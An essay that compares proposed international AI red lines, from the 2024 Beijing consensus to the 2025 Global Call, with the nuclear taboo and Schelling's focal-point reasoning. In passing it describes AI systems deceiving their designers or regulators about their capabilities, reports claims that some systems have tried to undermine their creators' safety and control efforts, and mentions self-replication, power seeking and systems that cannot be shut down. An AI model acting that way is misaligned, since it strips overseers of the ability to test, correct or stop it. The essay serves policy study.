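# International AI red lines and the nuclear taboo

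## The nuclear taboo and the logic of an absolute ban

AI red lines are limits that scientists, campaigners or governments say AI systems, or the people who use them, must not cross. One of the two best-known texts is the consensus statement issued in Beijing in March 2024 by the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. The other is the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which campaigners launched at the United Nations in September 2025. Much of the worry behind these texts concerns frontier models, the most capable general AI models at any given time. Developers increasingly run these models as AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks on their own and operate other software. Another worry is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then do the same.

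The phrase "red line" suggests a rule without exceptions. International security has few such rules, and the most famous is the nuclear taboo, the widely shared inhibition against the first use of nuclear weapons of any size. Whether AI red lines resemble it depends on what the taboo forbids and why anyone would want a rule that forbids even small or well-meant exceptions.

### What the taboo forbids

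The political scientist Nina Tannenwald (1999), in *The Nuclear Taboo*, defined the taboo as a de facto prohibition against the use of nuclear weapons. It is a belief about how states ought to behave, which Tannenwald distinguishes from how they do behave. States might leave the weapons unused for decades out of fear or for lack of occasion, but a taboo exists only if people also believe that using them would be wrong. "Taboo" is a stronger word than "norm", which covers any shared standard of right and wrong. Anthropologists apply "taboo" to prohibitions that protect a society from something dangerous, and the word implies that people obey without deliberating and expect something awful to follow a breach.

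Because the taboo is a belief, it can exist before there is much of a record of non-use to support it. In his Nobel lecture, *An Astonishing Sixty Years*, the economist Thomas Schelling (2005) recounts that the American Secretary of State John Foster Dulles wanted to get rid of the taboo and was already complaining of it in October 1953, only eight years after the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

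The taboo forbids only a narrow act. Tannenwald defines "use" as dropping or launching a nuclear weapon other than in a test, and "non-use" as nobody doing so first. The taboo therefore doesn't cover nuclear retaliation for a nuclear attack, or relying on the weapons to deter an enemy or reassure an ally. It doesn't cover threats either, though they may weaken it. Eryn MacDonald (2022), in *What Is the Nuclear Taboo and Is Putin About to Break It?*, argued that Russia's nuclear threats over Ukraine did not directly violate the taboo but eroded its foundation.

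The taboo also doesn't cover possession. *Stigmatizing the Bomb* (Tannenwald, 2005) contrasts it with the Hindu taboo on eating beef. Most taboos keep people away from the forbidden object, but the nuclear taboo allows states to build nuclear weapons, deploy them and rehearse using them. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 separately bars most countries from having nuclear weapons, though it lets five states keep theirs pending disarmament. The taboo grew stronger over the same decades in which governments built up their arsenals, which held nearly 70,000 warheads at the height of the arms race in the 1980s. Its history is therefore much stronger evidence about bans on using a capability than about bans on having one.

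The taboo is complete within its narrow field. Tannenwald writes that opprobrium has come to attach to all nuclear weapons, not just to large bombs or certain uses. She calls the rule a "bright line" norm, meaning that any crossing from non-use to use immediately puts everyone in a new world.

### Why "none" is easier to hold than "some"

A nuclear weapon's size is not obviously irrelevant. By the late 1950s American engineers had developed nuclear weapons small enough for ground troops to use locally, and some strategists concluded that these were just another form of artillery. Schelling (1980) answered them in an appendix to *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960. He accepted nearly everything they said about the weapons' effects but disagreed with them about how enemies manage to limit a war at all.

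Two countries at war usually cannot negotiate which weapons to leave out. Each has to guess what restraint the other will observe, knowing that the other is guessing too. They need a focal point, an option that parties settle on without negotiating because it stands out to all of them. Schelling proposed a game to show which options stand out. Several people separately write down a limit on the use of nuclear weapons, with no prior arrangement. The limit can refer to the size of the weapons, the targets, the number used per month, whether they are used in offence or defence, whether a warning is given, or anything else. The players win a prize only if they all write the same limit.

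Schelling predicted that players trying to choose the same limit would match only on simple ones that differ in kind from the alternatives, such as "none". A player who writes "no more than six weapons, under two kilotons, on military targets at least ten miles from a town" may have written a humane and sensible rule, but he will almost certainly lose because nobody else will have picked those numbers. The technology made every limit other than "none" even harder to match on, because weapons came in a nearly continuous range of sizes and uses, with no natural stopping point.

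Schelling returned to the point in *Arms and Influence* (1966), asking, "Ten nuclears? Why not eleven or twenty or a hundred?" Isegoria's blog post *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries* (2026) reprints long extracts from the book. If desperate situations justify use, how desperate must they be? If a bridge on the Yalu River is an acceptable target, another almost as compelling will soon turn up. More generally, if a rule permits *n* weapons, for any *n* above zero, the reason for allowing *n* supports *n* + 1 nearly as well, so the party that wants one more always has a respectable case. This reasoning fails between zero and one because going from none to one is a change in kind.

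Schelling found the same pattern elsewhere in war. The armies of the Second World War did not use gas. Each side could expect the other to understand a rule of "no gas", whereas allowing "some gas" would have raised many questions about where and on whom it could be used. He also thought that sending a single company of American infantry to fight for Israel would have looked like greater participation than sending five billion dollars' worth of fuel and ammunition.

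Schelling acknowledged some of the argument's limits. He claimed only that the game shows qualities such as simplicity and uniqueness can be given an objective meaning, not that it proves which rules will last. His players could also write "no limits at all", which stands out as clearly as "none". So the reasoning explains why a halfway rule is unstable, but not why the world ended up with restraint. Tannenwald develops this objection, arguing that focal points depend on culture and politics. People had to create the line between nuclear and conventional weapons and then defend it, she argues, with protest movements and non-nuclear states playing a large part.

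### A small warhead and a large bomb

Two aircraft could attack a column of tanks in an empty desert, one with a conventional bomb and the other with a nuclear warhead small enough to produce the same blast, say that of ten tons of TNT. By the end of the Eisenhower administration in January 1961, designers could already make nuclear weapons with a lower yield than the largest conventional explosives.

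An officer who judges weapons by their effects may well choose the nuclear warhead over ten tons of conventional explosive. The blast is equal, and the warhead weighs far less. It gives off radiation, but no civilians live nearby. Tannenwald's 2007 book *The Nuclear Taboo* describes a very similar real case. The United States did not use nuclear weapons in the 1991 Gulf War, even though a small one would have been useful against Iraqi troops in the desert without killing many civilians, and Iraq had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

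People who hold the taboo do not make the officer's comparison at all. Schelling describes two ways they have defended this. Some treated the difference between nuclear and ordinary weapons as an axiom, and held that anyone who had to ask why a small atomic bomb was worse than a large ordinary one would not understand the answer. Others argued from slippery slopes, and sometimes compared the first small weapon to "one little drink" for a recovering alcoholic. For example, a government might accept the ten-ton warhead because it is no worse than the bomb, then accept a weapon ten per cent larger for a slightly harder target, and continue in this way. After seventy-seven such increases, the yield would be about fifteen kilotons, roughly that of the Hiroshima bomb, although the government would never have approved a weapon much worse than the previous one. The rule against the ten-ton warhead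 works because it keeps the government from making the first comparison.

Oddly, the mildest weapons are therefore the most dangerous to the rule. The neutron bomb was a small device that killed with radiation and did comparatively little damage to buildings. Its opponents argued that commanders would be tempted to use it where other nuclear weapons were ruled out, and that this would blur the "firebreak" between nuclear and conventional war. President Carter did not put it into production, although, as Tannenwald notes, it was hardly more inhumane than the enormous warheads already in the arsenal. Schelling thought the firebreak argument valid, "whether or not it deserved to be decisive".

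That reservation matters because an absolute rule excludes good exceptions along with bad ones. Engineers had proposed using peaceful nuclear explosions to dig canals and harbours, but opponents feared that these would accustom the world to nuclear blasts. In the 1970s someone suggested generating clean electricity by setting off tiny thermonuclear bombs in underground caverns, and Schelling saw American arms controllers and energy analysts dismiss the idea unanimously and without argument. It may have been a poor idea for other reasons, but they did not investigate whether it was.

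In 1953, Dulles wanted the United States to break down the "false distinction" between nuclear and conventional weapons. He was right that nothing in a small nuclear warhead's blast sets it apart from a conventional one. Schelling replied that many useful distinctions are false in this sense. The ground a hundred miles north of the Soviet-Iranian border was much like the ground a hundred miles south of it, but both sides knew what sending an army across the border would mean.

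### Law, habit and threshold

A taboo can exist without a law, and no treaty that binds the nuclear powers forbids them to use nuclear weapons. In 1996 the International Court of Justice found that their use would "generally" be unlawful, but it could not decide whether this applied to a state acting in extreme self-defence with its survival at stake. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, in force since January 2021, is an attempt to turn the taboo into law, but no nuclear-armed state had joined when MacDonald wrote about it in 2022. The lack of a binding written ban has not obviously weakened the taboo. Schelling observed that unwritten conventions are sometimes harder to destroy than written ones, because they exist in people's minds rather than on paper.

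Habit is harder to tell apart from taboo, because the conduct looks the same from outside. The political scientist T. V. Paul prefers to call non-use a "tradition". In this view, as The Strategist's *Hiroshima, Nagasaki and seventy years of nuclear non-use* summarises it, states hold back because the consequences would be horrendous and their reputations would suffer. Scott Sagan also favours "tradition" and explains it mainly by prudence. After a breach, a habit that each state keeps only while the others do would no longer restrain anyone, but a taboo would still forbid the other states from using nuclear weapons. Tannenwald thinks the nuclear case is closer to a taboo, though she concedes it is more fragile than the taboo on incest, which survives many violations.

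A threshold is a different kind of rule. In AI policy, it is a level of capability or risk at which safeguards, a halt or a consultation become due. (Nuclear strategists use "nuclear threshold" to mean the bright line itself.) A legal alcohol limit for drivers is a threshold, while a recovering alcoholic who refuses even one drink is keeping a categorical rule. A legislature sets the drivers' limit and police measure it with a device, so it doesn't depend on drivers' own expectations.

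Limits above zero can therefore work, which is consistent with Schelling's argument because it applies to bargaining without words. With enough time and enough lawyers, he wrote in *Arms and Influence*, negotiators could have drawn a line across Korea almost anywhere. He added that open negotiation is difficult too, because it offers too many possible compromises and too many ways for the exact wording to favour one party. Still, the case for "none" is strongest where parties cannot talk or cannot measure what the other is doing, and it weakens as they become able to do both. Much of the disagreement about AI red lines is about which of these situations governments and AI companies are in.

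### Four marks of a categorical prohibition

A categorical prohibition is a ban on a kind of act that allows no weighing of costs and benefits and no small exceptions. Tannenwald's definition and Schelling's argument together suggest four marks by which to recognise one:

1. It holds whatever the stakes.
2. It holds at any scale.
3. Everyone can recognise the forbidden act.
4. A breach brings revulsion or punishment, and not a bargain over price.

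The nuclear taboo has these marks to different degrees. It does best on scale, as the ten-ton warhead shows, and on recognition, since a nuclear explosion in war is very public. It falls short on stakes. Tannenwald admits that governments still keep the weapons for a "last resort", a term whose meaning has shifted over time, and calls the taboo not fully robust. The survey experiment *Atomic Aversion* found that Americans judge nuclear use largely by its military utility. Even President Johnson's 1964 declaration that using the weapons would be "a political decision of the highest order" left their use as something a president might decide.

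Nobody knows how states would respond if one of them broke the taboo, because none has done so since the belief took hold. Tannenwald expects that if a rogue state used a nuclear weapon, others would have strong reasons not to answer in kind, partly to preserve the idea that only barbarians use such weapons. Schelling, writing around 1960, expected that the injured side would want to reply with nuclear weapons so as not to accept a submissive role. He thought the two sides would then use what they fired and what they held back to bargain over the rules for the next nuclear war.

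## What the 2024 and 2025 AI statements say

The Beijing statement came out of a meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) on 10 and 11 March 2024. Four computer scientists had convened the first dialogue near Oxford in October 2023: Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University in Beijing, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the Chinese internet company Baidu. According to the organisers' report, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), the first day's discussion ended in the statement, and the scientists presented it to senior Chinese officials and company heads on the second day. The officials were reportedly enthusiastic.

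Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #13*, a newsletter on Chinese AI policy, reported 24 signatories. They included Bengio, Yao and Geoffrey Hinton, all winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, and Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister. Two came from large Chinese developers: Zhang Peng, the head of Zhipu AI, and Li Hang, the head of research at ByteDance. IDAIS's *International Dialogues on AI Safety* lists nobody from a major American AI company among the Beijing statement's signatories, though a researcher at Anthropic signed the next statement. The signatures did not commit the companies to anything because, as Concordia AI pointed out, the statement had no binding requirements. Its Chinese title, which translates as "Beijing AI Safety International Consensus", was also milder than the English one and did not mention red lines.

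IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) proposed red lines as "an international coordination mechanism". It gave a non-exhaustive list of five, which the signatories promised to build on at later meetings.

### The five Beijing lines

The red line on replication and improvement comes closest to an all-or-nothing rule, because a system either copies itself or does not, and nobody has to decide how much copying is too much. "No AI system should be able to copy or improve itself", the scientists wrote, without "explicit human approval and assistance". They included both exact copies and new AI systems of similar or greater ability.

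But the line no longer applies once a person agrees. The statement does not specify who that person must be, what reasons would be good enough or how many copies one approval could cover. A company could have its AI systems design their own successors, with an engineer approving each generation and doing part of the work, and never cross the line. The nuclear equivalent is the rule that only a president may order a launch. That rule restricts who can make the decision, while the nuclear taboo is against the launch itself.

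"Improve" is also much vaguer than "copy". *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports that the AI researchers interviewed were divided over red lines on automated research. One complained that self-improvement is hard to define when even compiler optimisation, the automatic tuning of a program to run faster, might count. Another said that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the runaway improvement people are worried about. A ban on copying model files, for example, would be easy to state but would not stop a system from designing a better system.

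On power seeking, the scientists wrote, "No AI system should take actions to unduly increase its power and influence." The word "unduly" makes the ban depend on how much power and influence a system gains, not on what kind of action it takes. This leaves unclear whether the ban covers a persuasive answer to a user's question, or an agent acquiring more computing power to finish a harmless job. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, a companion article to the Global Call, suggests counting any action that gives the system "a substantially greater capability to achieve goals in future". This is more specific about what the system gains, but "substantially" is still a matter of degree.

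The article's other, more promising suggestion is that experts would classify some behaviour as definitely acceptable and some as definitely unacceptable, then study cases to shrink the grey area between them until little doubt remained. Courts refine vague laws in a similar way. But this process requires time and an authority whose rulings everyone accepts, and Schelling's players lacked both when they had to settle on a limit without talking.

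The first half of the line on weapons is that AI systems should not "substantially increase the ability of actors to design weapons of mass destruction". Textbooks and search engines already increase that ability a little, so a regulator would have to choose a baseline and decide what counts as a substantial increase above it. The size of the increase also depends on who receives the help. A page of laboratory advice might add nothing to what a state weapons programme knows and be useless to a beginner who cannot follow it, yet give a graduate student exactly the information they were missing. In *AI red lines* (2025), Russell and other members of a World Economic Forum council listed advice on such weapons among the lines that are difficult to define clearly.

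The second half says that AI systems should not violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions. It has no qualifier of degree and, as written, is one of the strictest phrases in the statement. Those conventions bind states, however, so someone would still have to work out what it means for software to violate one.

The cyberattack line covers systems "able to autonomously execute cyberattacks" that cause "serious financial losses or equivalent harm". The scientists did not specify how large a loss counts as serious. Losing a million dollars would ruin a small firm but barely affect a large bank. If a million is not serious, 1.1 million is hardly different, and a nuclear power can use much the same reasoning to go from ten weapons to eleven. "Autonomously" is also open to dispute, since a person might choose the target and leave everything else to the machine.

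The red line on deception does not cover lying to users. It covers a system that can "consistently cause its designers or regulators to misunderstand" how likely or how able it is to cross the other lines, and so protects the tests on which those lines depend. Read literally, "consistently" permits a system that fools its testers only occasionally. Even if that word were changed, a system that broke this line skilfully would leave its overseers believing that it had not, whereas a nuclear explosion is an obvious breach.

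Four of the five lines therefore depend on degree words, and the line on replication depends on human approval. The drafters had good reason for these qualifiers. Without "unduly", an agent would break the power-seeking line whenever it got access to one more database for its work. Without "substantially", an AI chemistry tutor would break the weapons line. Governments can give up every nuclear explosion in war and carry on more or less as before, but a general AI assistant would not be useful if its influence, or the chemistry it teaches, were reduced to zero. So "none", a workable answer for Schelling's players, is not workable for much of what the Beijing scientists feared.

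The wording also differs on whether a system must be unable to do something or must only refrain from doing it. The scientists wrote that no system should "be able to" cross the lines on replication, cyberattacks and deception. The line on power seeking covers "actions", and the weapons line covers a system's effect on what people can do. An AI system that could copy itself but never did would violate a ban on the ability to copy itself, but not a ban on copying. The nuclear taboo restrains only action, so its record is at best indirect evidence that the three lines on ability could hold.

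### Registration, market access and the burden of proof

The Beijing scientists also proposed a plan for enforcing their five red lines. Governments would immediately require developers to register AI models and training runs above certain thresholds of computing power or capability. Officials would then know which advanced systems existed in their country and could stop dangerous ones from spreading. National regulators would adopt common requirements, and international auditors would check each country's rules against them. A country whose rules fell short would lose access to global markets. It would therefore be penalized for weak regulation before any AI system had crossed a line, whereas people expect the penalty for breaking the nuclear taboo to come after a country uses a nuclear weapon.

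The scientists also wanted developers to show, through rigorous tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs, that their systems would not cross the lines. This may be the statement's most demanding requirement. The companion article to the Global Call considers whether the makers of large language models, the kind of AI behind today's chatbots, could meet such a burden, and concludes that "probably they cannot". The article accepts that those developers would have to start again with a different design. If developers must prove that their systems will not cross a vague line, that line can forbid more than a precise one that requires no proof.

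Finally, the scientists called on AI developers and government funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. Concordia AI noted that two signatories, Zhang Hongjiang and Ya-Qin Zhang, had each individually and publicly called for a lower minimum, with Zhang Hongjiang suggesting 10 or 15 per cent.

### What Venice and Shanghai added

At the next dialogue, in Venice in September 2024, the participants worked on ways to prevent breaches of the Beijing lines, according to the organisers' summary, *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024). Their main addition, proposed in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), was a set of "early-warning thresholds" below the lines. These are levels of capability at which a model may cross a red line or come close to it.

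A model below these levels would need only limited testing. Before deploying a model above them, the developer would have to submit a safety case, a reasoned and quantitative argument that the design is safe. States could also require independent experts to approve the safety case before any further training. The scientists wanted monitoring to continue after release, with automatic checks that would shut a model down if someone ran it outside the conditions covered by its safety case. They also called for an international body to bring national safety authorities together, and for research into how one state could verify another's claims.

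So within six months the same group had put thresholds and red lines into a single scheme. The thresholds are easier to defend than the lines because they can be approximate. If one is slightly too low, a developer does some unnecessary paperwork. But a safety case brings back the weighing of risks that a categorical prohibition is supposed to exclude. In the version of the statement printed in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* (Gardels, 2024), in the magazine Noema, a developer had to demonstrate "a low probability of harm", which still allows some risk.

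The participants who met in Shanghai from 22 to 25 July 2025 concentrated on deception. They had earlier treated most of the danger as lying in the future, but now wrote that some existing systems had shown the "capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts". They asked for safety assurance from developers, research on systems that are safe by design, and "Global Verifiable Red Lines", with an international body to coordinate standards and verification. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) describes these red lines as "behavioral", and IDAIS explains them as limits on actions that AI must never take. This shifts the focus from what systems should be able to do, as in the Beijing wording, to actions that an observer might detect.

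Describing the lines themselves as "verifiable" was also new, although the Beijing scientists had already called for methods of testing them. The fifth dialogue, in London in 2026, turned to misuse by people. According to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026), the signatories warned that unskilled groups would gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year. Their priorities included protecting critical infrastructure and strengthening safeguards on frontier models.

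### The Global Call

On 22 September 2025, eighteen months after the Beijing statement, the journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner Maria Ressa announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines at a high-level meeting for the United Nations' eightieth anniversary. Three organisations ran the campaign: the French Center for AI Safety, The Future Society, and Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence, which Russell founded. Some of the team had expected to finish the call within ten days of the Paris AI summit in February 2025, but it took them seven months.

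The launch announcement, *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (Global Call for AI Red Lines, 2025), listed more than 200 prominent individuals and 70 organisations as signatories. Ten of the individuals were Nobel laureates and nine were former heads of state or ministers, among them Mary Robinson of Ireland and Juan Manuel Santos of Colombia. By mid-2026 the totals had passed 300 individuals and 90 organisations. Many of the Beijing scientists signed again. Senior people at American companies also signed as individuals, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's chief information security officer, Jason Clinton. The list of organisations includes the Chinese developer Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, but not OpenAI or Anthropic.

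The four-paragraph Global Call for AI Red Lines urges governments to reach an international agreement on "clear and verifiable red lines" and have them in operation, with "robust enforcement mechanisms", by the end of 2026. It lists dangers, from engineered pandemics to mass unemployment, but does not specify any red lines. It also calls for all providers of advanced AI to be "accountable to shared thresholds".

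The absolute language is in the questions and answers that the organisers published alongside the Call, which define red lines as prohibitions on uses or behaviours "deemed too dangerous to permit under any circumstances". This definition dates from the launch, when AFP reported it in a story carried by Space Daily. But the organisers warn that their answers may not capture every signatory's views. A signatory could agree with every word of the Call and still want thresholds that trigger safeguards, such as those that AI companies promised in Seoul in 2024 to set.

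The organisers also explain that the campaign "does not focus on endorsing any specific red lines", and leave the definitions to talks between scientists and diplomats. This made the Call easier to sign, since people who would disagree about specific red lines could still agree that there should be some. It also means that the Call does not supply a focal point, because it does not specify any limits.

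The 2025 Global Call for AI Red Lines asked for an operational agreement by the end of 2026. The route suggested in the organisers' published answers was less demanding. By the same date, it would have produced either a General Assembly resolution inviting negotiations or a statement by willing governments that could launch them.

The drafters argued for some time about the word "extinction". The Beijing scientists had warned of "catastrophic or even existential risks", and several of the Call's supporters were disappointed to find nothing similar in it. The organisers said they left the word out because it would have kept most of the heads of state and organisations from signing. They wrote instead about the loss of "meaningful human control", which they regard as the step before most of the worst outcomes, including extinction. Early signatories had also told them that policymakers would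 find this wording more concrete. The choice seems to have worked as a way to build a coalition. The drawback is that "meaningful" control is a matter of degree, unlike extinction, which is one of the few harms in this debate that is not.

The organisers also did not propose a red line against superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything. They reasoned that their example about self-improvement would cover the systems that lead up to it.

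### Limits on people and limits on machines

The organisers divide their examples into use red lines, which limit what people and organisations may do with AI, and behaviour red lines, which limit what an AI system itself may do or be able to do. For example, a law forbidding the police to run a camera network that identifies everyone in a square would be a use red line. A behaviour red line would prohibit an AI agent whose owner has asked it to find a lost dog from watching the neighbours through their webcams, even though this might help.

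The World Economic Forum article also distinguishes limits on people from limits on machines, and it connects the distinction with enforcement. Governments usually enforce limits on people by punishing violations afterwards. For machines, they can also require safe design in advance, as they do with aircraft. The nuclear taboo is a limit on people, because people decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

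Six of the ten examples in the Global Call for AI Red Lines concern uses of AI: nuclear command, lethal autonomous weapons, mass surveillance, impersonation of humans, the safety of children and large-scale persuasion. The other four concern how AI systems behave, and cover cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, self-replication, and systems that nobody can shut down once people lose control of them. But the duty falls on people in all ten, because even the behaviour examples prohibit developing, deploying or releasing a certain kind of system.

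Two of the campaign's behaviour examples rework Beijing red lines. The Beijing statement ruled out any self-improvement without human approval and assistance. The campaign's version covers only systems capable of "significantly improving themselves" without authorisation, and it drops the requirement that a human assist. For weapons, the campaign removes a qualifier instead, prohibiting the deployment of any system that "facilitates" their development, rather than only those that do so "substantially". A regulator would have to restore that qualifier to this apparently absolute ban, because even a general science assistant could facilitate weapons development to some degree.

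Governments have so far found it easier to write limits on AI uses than on AI capabilities. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that prohibitions on uses were more numerous and more strictly enforceable than prohibitions on capabilities. About half of the use prohibitions were in binding law. The same study describes the Global Call as focused mainly on capabilities, though it also covers uses.

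The table checks the wording of each red line against the first three marks of a categorical prohibition. "Yes" under stakes means the wording allows no exception for a good cause. "Yes" under scale means even the smallest instance counts as a breach. The table omits the fourth mark, revulsion or punishment after a breach, because it depends on how people react and can't be judged from the wording.

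| Line | Whatever the stakes? | At any scale? | Can everyone recognise a breach? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Beijing statement** | | | |
| Replication or improvement | No: a human may approve it | Yes, except that new systems count only if similarly able or better | Copying often, improvement rarely |
| Power seeking | No: "unduly" invites a justification | No: "unduly" | No |
| Weapon development | Yes | No for help with design ("substantially"), yes for violating the conventions | No: it depends on what the user already knows |
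| Cyberattacks | Yes | No: "serious" | The damage often, the system's autonomy rarely |
| Deception | Yes | No: "consistently" | No: a skilful breach stays hidden |
| **Global Call examples** | | | |
| Nuclear command | Yes | Yes for launch authority, no for other decisions ("critical") | The rule is clear, but command systems are secret |
| Lethal autonomous weapons | Yes | Yes: one death counts | No: "meaningful" human control is open to dispute |
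| Mass surveillance and social scoring | Yes | No: "mass" | Partly |
| Impersonating a human | Yes | Yes | Yes, from a record of the conversation |
| Children's safety | Yes | Yes | Yes for sexual abuse images, no for hidden manipulation |
| Large-scale persuasion | Yes | No: "large populations" | No |
| Cyberoffensive agents | No: only "uncontrolled" release | No: "critical" infrastructure | Partly |
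| Weapons of mass destruction | Yes | Yes on paper, though "facilitate" has no clear lower limit | No |
| Self-replication | No: a human may authorise it | Yes for copying, no for improvement ("significantly") | Copying often, improvement rarely |
| Systems nobody can shut down | Yes | Yes | Only when someone tries to shut one down |

The lines that do best are the bans on giving AI the authority to launch nuclear weapons, on AI that passes itself off as human and on AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. All three are limits on use, and none was on the Beijing list. Breaking any of them involves an event that either happened or did not, such as someone handing over the launch decision or a chatbot failing to disclose that it is a machine. The lines about losing control of AI, which worried the Beijing scientists most, do much worse. More work could improve their wording, a hope the companion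 article expresses, but part of the difficulty is in the subject. Influence and skill grow gradually, as a bomb's yield does, and have no equivalent of the step from a conventional weapon to a nuclear one.

### Which nuclear history the authors had in mind

The Beijing statement appeals to nuclear history, though neither the Beijing scientists nor the organisers of the Global Call used the word "taboo". It says that coordination between scientists and governments "in the depths of the Cold War" helped to avert a thermonuclear catastrophe, and it calls for people to coordinate again. After Venice, Gardels compared the dialogues to the 1955 manifesto by Albert Einstein and Bertrand Russell and to the Pugwash conferences that grew out of it, where scientists from East and West met from 1957 onwards. He credits Pugwash with influencing the Partial Test Ban Treaty, the Non-Proliferation Treaty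 and the conventions on chemical and biological weapons. This is a history of experts advising negotiators, whereas Tannenwald stresses protest movements.

The Call's organisers also cite treaties as precedents, including the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Chemical and Biological Weapons Conventions, the ban on landmines and the Montreal Protocol, under which governments phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. The Chemical Weapons Convention prohibits a whole class of weapon and has inspectors, while the Montreal Protocol reduced quantities over time. The Biological Weapons Convention had no means of verification, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its biological weapons programme after signing it. The organisers gave this as their reason for demanding verification and enforcement.

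*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) places red lines in the stricter part of this tradition, tracing them to the bans on chemical weapons, biological weapons and landmines, which treat some risks as intolerable rather than trying to manage them. The paper still describes the Global Call as an appeal for "clear and verifiable thresholds".

To explain how a behaviour red line would work in practice, advocates usually compare it with the safety rules for nuclear power rather than the taboo on nuclear weapons. The World Economic Forum article and the companion article to the Call both use nuclear power stations and aircraft as examples, and Xue Lan, a Tsinghua dean who signed the Beijing statement, compared international "bottom lines" on AI with the rules for civil aviation. Before starting a reactor, its operator must prove that the chance of a meltdown is extraordinarily small. This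 strict standard is still a threshold of acceptable risk, which regulators set by the kind of calculation that people who hold the nuclear taboo refuse to make.

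## The case for absolute prohibitions on AI

Campaigners for absolute limits doubt that anyone can yet calculate how likely an AI system far more capable than people would be to escape control. Engineers can use records of past failures to estimate how often a reactor's pumps will fail. Nobody has comparable records for such AI systems, and the campaigners do not want anyone to collect them by trial and error.

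### A line drawn in advance

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who directs the French Center for AI Safety and was one of the Global Call's lead organisers, argues that AI is becoming dangerous gradually. He does not expect a sharp break between today's models and superintelligence, or a disaster big enough to serve as a warning. In his view, people could pass the point of no return without noticing, so a red line must be in place before then to be useful.

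The slippery-slope argument about small nuclear warheads can also be applied to AI development. If each model is only slightly more capable than the last, a regulator who compares each release with the previous one will approve them all. Gradual growth makes an AI red line hard to place, but Segerie sees it as also the reason to have one. The argument supports choosing a stopping point in advance, but it doesn't establish where that point should be, and it supports a numerical limit as much as a total ban.

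Segerie accepts that a red line can be drawn too early. In 2019 OpenAI was afraid to publish GPT-2, an early language model. He thinks the caution was reasonable given what people knew then, but that banning models as capable as GPT-2's successor, GPT-3, would probably have been a mistake. Because some red lines could do more harm than good, he would probably limit them to severe international risks.

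*AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, the Global Call's companion article, gives another reason to act in advance: fines and even criminal penalties cannot deter behaviour that leads to an irreversible loss of control. After a permanent loss of control, unlike after an oil spill, there might be no court able to collect a fine.

Segerie also worries about who interprets the limits. Many AI companies already set their own, but he finds these often weak or vague, and a company can reinterpret a vague rule to let its next, more powerful model through. Events in August 2026 gave this worry some support. OpenAI's safety policy requires it to halt development of a model with "critical" hacking ability until it has specified adequate safeguards. That month, the company announced that it could no longer rule out such ability in one of its models. *Nobody Is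 Prepared for Superintelligent AI* (Bilge and Miotti, 2026) cites a Financial Times report, published soon afterwards, that OpenAI had dismantled the team that assesses whether a model has reached a dangerous level. These events don't prove that OpenAI changed its limit, but the company had both set the limit and employed the people who judged whether a model had crossed it.

The Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) includes the complaint that earlier that year Anthropic had abandoned its promise to pause unsafe development. The institute, a think tank concerned with extreme risks, has become one of the main campaigners for a ban on superintelligence.

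### What rivals can agree on

The organisers of the Global Call for AI Red Lines describe prohibitions as "the lowest common denominator on which states can agree". HOLO's *Global Call for AI Red Lines to End Big Tech Impunity* (2025) quotes Segerie as saying at the launch that if nations could not yet agree on what they wanted to do with AI, "they must at least agree on what AI must never do".

The United States and China want different things from AI, but neither would gain from an engineered pandemic or from a system that nobody controls. A shared ban would also remove one reason to race, because a company that gives up a dangerous line of research may fall behind unless all its competitors give it up too.

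As evidence, the organisers cite the two countries' 2024 agreement that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. They also held six workshops in five countries and report that the same six worries came up independently at each workshop: help with weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, hacking, lethal autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and harm to children.

The workshops are weak evidence. Many people who attend a workshop on red lines probably favour them already, and agreeing that hacking is a worry is much easier than agreeing which hacking tools to forbid. The nuclear agreement is better evidence because the leaders of two rival powers made it. But they probably gave up little, since neither country had announced any wish to let a machine decide on a launch. A ban on something that both governments are racing to build would be much harder to agree on.

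### Short rules and stigma

In *AI Needs a Ten Commandments*, L. Rafael Reif (2026), a former president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues that rules for AI should be brief. He observes that AI companies publish long documents on how their models should behave and that legislators are drafting more, but few people read them. He argues that unclear rules risk becoming negotiable, that violations of a long document are hard to spot, and that the biblical commandments worked partly because everyone could tell at once when someone had broken one.

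Reif proposes a "moral floor" that all nations developing AI would agree on. For example, humanity would keep ultimate authority over AI, and AI would be forbidden to evade human oversight, deceive, cause harm or exploit the vulnerable. The floor would include only strict prohibitions, and a human supervisor would decide about behaviour that is objectionable only in some cases.

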